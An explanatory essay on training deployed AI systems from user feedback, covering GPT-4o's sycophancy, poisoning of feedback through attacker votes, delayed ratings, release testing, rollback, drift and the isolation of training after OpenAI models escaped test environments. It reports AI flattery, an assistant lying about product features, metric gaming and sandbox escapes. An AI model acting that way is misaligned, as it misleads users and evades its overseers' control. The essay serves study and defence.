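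This gives Cursor's argument some support, since public complaints exposed within two days what the tests had missed. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that the last couple of updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had experienced that version's milder flattery for about a month without forcing a reversal.

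The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably didn't cause most of these cases. The reporting also can't show how much any reward signal contributed.

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

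### Users who corrupt the feedback on purpose

GPT-4o's users gave sincere feedback, but some people try to make an agent worse. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and took down after 16 hours. Outsiders know little about how Tay learned. Microsoft claimed on Tay's website that it got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first repeated other people's offensive remarks and then began producing its own.

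Microsoft blamed the behavior of its chatbot Tay on a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company didn't explain what the vulnerability was. The hostile messages may have changed Tay's model, or they may only have shaped its replies at the time, since a bot can repeat what users write without learning from it. The episode therefore shows how quickly people may attack a public bot, but it provides little evidence of what hostile feedback does to a policy.

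In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. They trained small open models on a mixture of ordinary feedback and the attacker's votes. In one experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and supported a false claim about an invented animal. The model's rate of choosing the false claim in multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

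Adding honest feedback offered limited protection, because the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without poisoning and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other things and don't cancel them.

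The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. In most of these tests, it gave the answers about the animal and the financial news that it had learned before the attack. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding problems contained a known security flaw, perhaps because it could already produce the insecure pattern and the attack only had to make that pattern more likely.

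These experiments used every poisoned vote in training. If a company trained on a random 1% of its votes, an attacker would have to cast about 10,000 poisoned votes to get 100 into training. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. Still, a company can't rely on its size alone for protection.

Mathematical guarantees against such attacks exist only for much simpler systems. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a way to certify how well a learning algorithm withstands an attacker who adapts as the algorithm learns. One of its tests used helpfulness ratings, with a reward model that was just a weighted sum of text features.

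### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Someone who rates a conversation as it ends is rating the outcome they expect, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Exaggeration no longer helps once they know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on either immediate or delayed ratings. When a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer had it, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that some did, while the one trained on delayed ratings admitted that none did.

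The researchers trained the assistants using language models that played the customers and simulated what happened after each purchase. They then tested the assistants with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs. In the table, ratings run from 1 to 5. Utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one at the lowest price.

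| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those couldn't have told the honest assistant from the dishonest one. This is strong evidence for delayed ratings when the outcome soon becomes clear, but weaker evidence for them when advice takes years to show results. Delay also can't help if users never discover the truth, and in the Claude conversations, most people who had formed false beliefs kept them.

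Weighting long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, has a related problem, because companies often measure it by whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that hearts correlated with users returning in their second week. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users also returned more often to HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw. Someone who depends on a flattering chatbot comes back every day, so rewarding return visits could make the problem worse. A better measure would record what happened to the user's work, such as whether the code still ran a month later.

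Developers can also add reward signals that don't depend on the user. When hearts had a weight of 0.1, Meta's separate rewards kept the loss of helpfulness to 4%, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they haven't tested this. An independent judge also has weaknesses, as Williams and colleagues found with their filter.

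Checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion are harder to exploit. Software could check the tool's record whenever the model claims a booking succeeded, and penalise the model if the two don't match. Cursor's first repair was of this kind, since the validity of a tool call doesn't depend on what the user thinks of the answer. But most personal advice has no such record to check against, so developers still have to rely on a judgement that the model may learn to influence.

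## Testing, releasing and reversing updates to a system in use

Every fix to a reward or training method reaches users as an updated policy, which may have new faults. How thoroughly developers can check for them depends largely on how often they release updates.

### Updating during use or between releases

If conditions change at a random moment, users of a system that is updated every 90 days wait an average of 45 days for the next version, while users of one updated every five hours wait an average of two and a half hours. But collecting data, training and testing also have to fit into those five hours, which leaves no time for a week of expert review.

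Researchers working on HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages physical activity, can let an agent learn from each user response and still revise the whole system before the next group uses it. Gazi and colleagues describe four deployments: one for sedentary adults in the American Midwest, two for adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and one for adults with obesity in the Southwest. In an early design for the fifth, the agent decides several times a day whether to suggest a walk, and its reward is the person's commitment to being active that day.

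In clinical trials, researchers often have to finalize the learning algorithm and all its settings beforehand, because changing them midway can invalidate the results. The policy may still change daily, but the algorithm that updates it stays the same, so researchers can test that algorithm on simulated participants before the trial starts. However, if they discover a flaw in the reward halfway through, they have to either leave it uncorrected or risk invalidating the results.

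An agent that learns from only one person has little data, so its early decisions may be poor. Pooling everyone's data speeds up learning but pulls the policy towards the average user, so a night-shift worker might get suggestions at times that suit people who work during the day.

### Checks before and after a release

A *regression test* reruns a fixed set of tasks to check whether a new version fails at something the old one could do. Cursor runs such tests on each new Composer checkpoint, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. Jackson and colleagues write that the company releases the checkpoint if there are no significant regressions.

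Updates that each make the agent slightly worse can repeatedly pass this check. If the agent solves 60% of the 500 tasks in a benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the developers might ignore any drop of less than 4 points. If each update lowers the score by 0.3 points, every update would pass, but the 33 updates that a five-hour cycle allows in a week would lower it by about 10 points. Developers can detect this cumulative loss by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed version from a week or a month earlier.

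A fixed test also covers only situations its designers thought of. OpenAI adds variety by replaying records of staff sessions with its coding agent, Codex, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. A replay uses realistic requests, but it can't show how the staff member would have responded to a different answer.

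The next safeguard is to release the update to a small share of users first. Suppose a fault deletes files in one session out of 10,000, and the product has a million sessions a day. A release to 1% of users covers about 2,080 sessions in five hours, so the fault has a 19% chance of occurring at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 sessions, which means keeping the release at 1% of users for three days or expanding it to about 14% for five hours. A company that replaces its model every five hours therefore has to expose more people to find rare faults.

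OpenAI's staff use a new model in their daily work before the public gets it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code at this stage, and that OpenAI regards even this internal release as a large change in risk.

Developers need a rule for stopping a release, preferably written before they see any results. If they watch 20 independent measures and treat any change with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as an alarm, a harmless update has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. After enough false alarms, people start explaining away the real ones. Developers would do better to choose a few measures and set a limit for each, such as stopping if the share of responses with edits falls a tenth below its level among users still on the old version. Cursor's monitoring caught the fall in Composer's edits, but Jackson and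 colleagues don't mention a limit set in advance. Without such a limit, good average results can easily outweigh a warning, as they did when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A stopping rule can also assign the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

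The last safeguard is *rollback*, putting an earlier checkpoint back into use. Developers have to save everything that affected the old version's behaviour, including its system prompt and safety filters. Rollback restores the policy but doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Code it wrote may already be in someone's product, and records of its sessions may still be in the training data. If the reward caused the fault, further training will produce it again until somebody changes the reward. The old version may also have faults, as the one OpenAI restored after the GPT-4o episode did. On a robot, the old version may no longer suit gears that have since worn.

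### Harms slower than the update cycle

Composer usually got feedback within an hour. That is long enough for a programmer to notice that an edit doesn't work, but a security flaw may stay hidden for months. If someone finds one after 90 days, Composer could have had 432 updates since it wrote the flawed code. Cursor could trace the cause only if it had recorded which checkpoint wrote each edit. By then, training might also have rewarded the same pattern many times because users kept the code.

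Code that works today may also be hard to maintain. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to score well on a complexity measure. A programmer might accept each function and only discover a year later that nobody can follow the program. People may also lose the habit of reading code closely, and that harm would itself reduce complaints.

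To look for gradual harms that a five-hour comparison would miss, a company can keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version for several months and compare their finished work with everyone else's. This *holdback* may leave the group with a worse version, and it measures the combined effect of hundreds of updates, so it does not show which one caused a decline.

Health researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about comes late, such as a person's cardiovascular health after six months. Gazi and colleagues describe methods that build a substitute reward from earlier outcomes with a causal link to the later one. This gives the agent something to learn from each day, but the agent may learn to raise the substitute without improving the later outcome. For example, someone could report every morning that they are strongly committed to being active but never go for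 a walk. Researchers therefore still have to measure the final outcome, even if it comes too late to train on.

### Drift over many updates

A policy can move a long way through updates that each look harmless. A common check is the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF, which ties the policy to a reference policy, π_ref. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy for a single decision gives each action a probability proportional to

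π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / λ)

Suppose the reference policy chooses the second of two actions 1% of the time. If that action earns 0.23 more reward than the first and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, its odds rise tenfold and the new policy chooses it about 9% of the time. With λ = 0.05, its odds rise a hundredfold and the new policy chooses it about half the time. A larger penalty therefore makes the agent slower to adopt unusual actions, whether they are harmful tricks or good responses to new situations.

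The KL penalty limits total drift only if the reference policy stays fixed. Suppose a robot's movement follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each update shifts the mean by 0.1σ. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is the square of the shift divided by 2σ², or 0.005 for one update. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10σ and the divergence from the original policy is 50. But if each new checkpoint becomes the next reference, the divergence measured at each update is still only 0.005.

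Even with a fixed reference, the penalty can stay small after a dangerous change because it is an average. If the policy behaves very differently in one conversation out of 10,000, with a divergence of 5 there and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.0005. Developers still have to test rare situations separately.

RECAP limits drift by starting each round of training from the same pretrained checkpoint, using all the data collected so far. The policy can regain a skill it forgot in the last round if the data still contains examples of it. Mistaken labels also stay in the data, so restarting prevents damage from building up in the network but not in the dataset. Retraining this way also takes more computation than making a small change to the current model, which is a serious obstacle to releasing a new version every five hours.

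Both checks tie the policy to an earlier state of the world. As conditions change, the reference becomes a poor guide and developers have to replace it. It makes sense to do this after a thorough review, so an otherwise fast update process will include an occasional slow release.

### When the users change too

Developers often judge an update by comparing results before and after it, but the users may have changed in the meantime. In this invented example, a coding agent gets worse for both of its user groups.

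| Users | Share of edits before | Edits kept before | Share of edits after | Edits kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 50% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Newcomers | 50% | 60% | 20% | 57% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81.8% |

The overall rate rises by nearly seven points because newcomers, who keep fewer edits, now make up a smaller share of the total. With the original mix of users, the rate after the update would have been 72.5%, a fall of 2.5 points. The agent may have caused the change in mix by frustrating newcomers until they left. The next round of training would then include fewer of their reactions and do less to improve the agent for them.

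An A/B test avoids much of this problem because both versions run at the same time on randomly chosen users. It still misleads if the company counts only users who stay, or if the groups affect each other. Two programmers on the same project may use different versions, and bad code from one version can make the other's task harder. If reactions from both groups train one shared model, each group also influences how the agent treats the other. Gazi and colleagues make the same point about pooled health data, where one participant's results depend on what the agent learned from the others, so standard statistical methods that assume independent participants do not apply directly.

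The agent's choices also determine what developers can learn later. If HeartSteps stopped suggesting walks on rainy evenings, nobody would find out whether people had bought raincoats. To avoid this, developers can make the agent try each reasonable action occasionally and record the probability of its choice. They can then estimate how a different policy would have done:

estimated reward = average of [r · π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

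If the old policy suggested a walk on 10% of rainy evenings and the new one always would, each of those suggestions counts ten times. The estimate is noisy because it depends on few examples. If the old policy never suggested a walk in the rain, no examples exist to reweight. This formula covers only single decisions. In a long sequence, the ratios multiply, so the noise grows quickly.

Theorists usually measure online learning by *regret*, the gap between the total reward the best possible policy would have received and the total the agent received. Gazi and colleagues note that nobody can calculate regret for a real deployment, because nobody knows how the best policy would have done. A falling reward could mean that the agent is getting worse, or that the task has become harder and no policy could do better. Running a fixed older version alongside the new one helps distinguish these explanations.

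### Keeping training off the internet

A model can do harm before its release, which none of these safeguards account for. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

A smaller breach followed on 20 September. An agent on a training task that involved searching exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule from August covered this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

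OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access for frontier-model training. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

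OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the later rules. Models train in isolation and must pass one safety review before staff can use them outside it and another before public release. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers in tests. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, software automatically stops the job.

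OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out such stops. It connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too. In September, however, most of the delay came between the alert and the decision, so the automatic stop should help more, if the monitoring detects the breach.

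In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, although OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

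OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

Isolating an agent during training costs money and also restricts methods that need live interaction. An agent learning to search without internet access has to practise on stored pages, which go out of date. An assistant that learns from its users can't be isolated from them, but its developers can separate acting from training. A checkpoint that has passed review works with users under ordinary limits, its records go to an isolated training system, and the updated version is reviewed before anyone uses it. If that review took two days and Cursor waited for it before collecting more data, its five-hour cycle would allow about three updates a week instead of 33. Continuing to train during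 the review would save time, but the new data would come from an older policy than the one being trained.

Most of the danger from a robot is physical, and disconnecting its training computer from the internet doesn't prevent collisions. A small policy that only moves an arm therefore benefits more from limits on force and speed. Network isolation makes most sense for models that can write code and find weaknesses in software.

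### Approving changes in advance

Regulators usually assess a product before its release, which is awkward if the product keeps changing. The European Union and the United States therefore let developers describe changes in advance, much as HeartSteps researchers finalize their learning algorithm before a trial.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. The coding agent that drove newcomers away would be an example if it were high-risk. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the developer planned in advance and documented at the first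 assessment don't count as substantial.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's ban on certain manipulative practices has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers some systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it can apply even if the developer did not intend the effect.

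In the US, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority in December 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. The FDA's final guidance for AI software followed in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing them
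- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, it could use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that detects tumours, provided that the new version meets the accuracy targets in the protocol. It couldn't use the plan to turn the program into one that recommends treatment. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, but recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

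That condition suits RECAP's rounds of training better than a system that learns from every reaction. A developer can promise to retrain on new images, but can't list every behaviour, such as Composer's excessive questions, that an open-ended reward might encourage. A plan can still require the developer to stop a release when a measured result leaves an agreed range, but this only works for faults the developer knows how to measure. Most coding assistants and general chatbots fall outside both sets of rules, so their developers largely decide for themselves how much checking an update needs.

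### Whether users agreed to teach the system

Patients in a clinical trial normally give informed consent before treatment starts, but someone who deletes a line of suggested code may not know that the deletion is training data, or that it can change what other people see a few hours later. A general permission to "improve the service" doesn't make this clear. A useful consent request would tell people which reactions are used for training, whether anyone will read the surrounding conversation, and whether they can refuse and still use the product.

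An opt-out can also have exceptions. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of training, but has told them that it may still train on a whole conversation if they rate a reply in it. Someone who clicks thumbs-down to complain may therefore share more than they intended.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that trains on personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or its own "legitimate interests". If it relies on consent, users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. If it relies on legitimate interests, users can object. In either case, the company can delete a conversation from its records, but to reliably remove the conversation's influence on the model, it would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without that conversation. With five-hour update cycles, removing a month-old conversation would mean redoing more than 140 updates.

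The person who agrees to the terms may also not be the one who provides the feedback. An employer can accept a coding assistant's terms for all its programmers, and a robot in a home films guests who have not agreed to anything. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Such a version could keep what the model learns from a company's staff within that company, and it would also make it easier for them to work out whose reactions had changed the agent.

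Asking users for permission to collect their reactions also changes the data. If people with sensitive work refuse more often, the agent learns less about the jobs where mistakes matter most. Developers can partly make up for this by paying volunteers to do similar work or by testing those jobs separately, but both take longer than collecting users' reactions without their knowledge.
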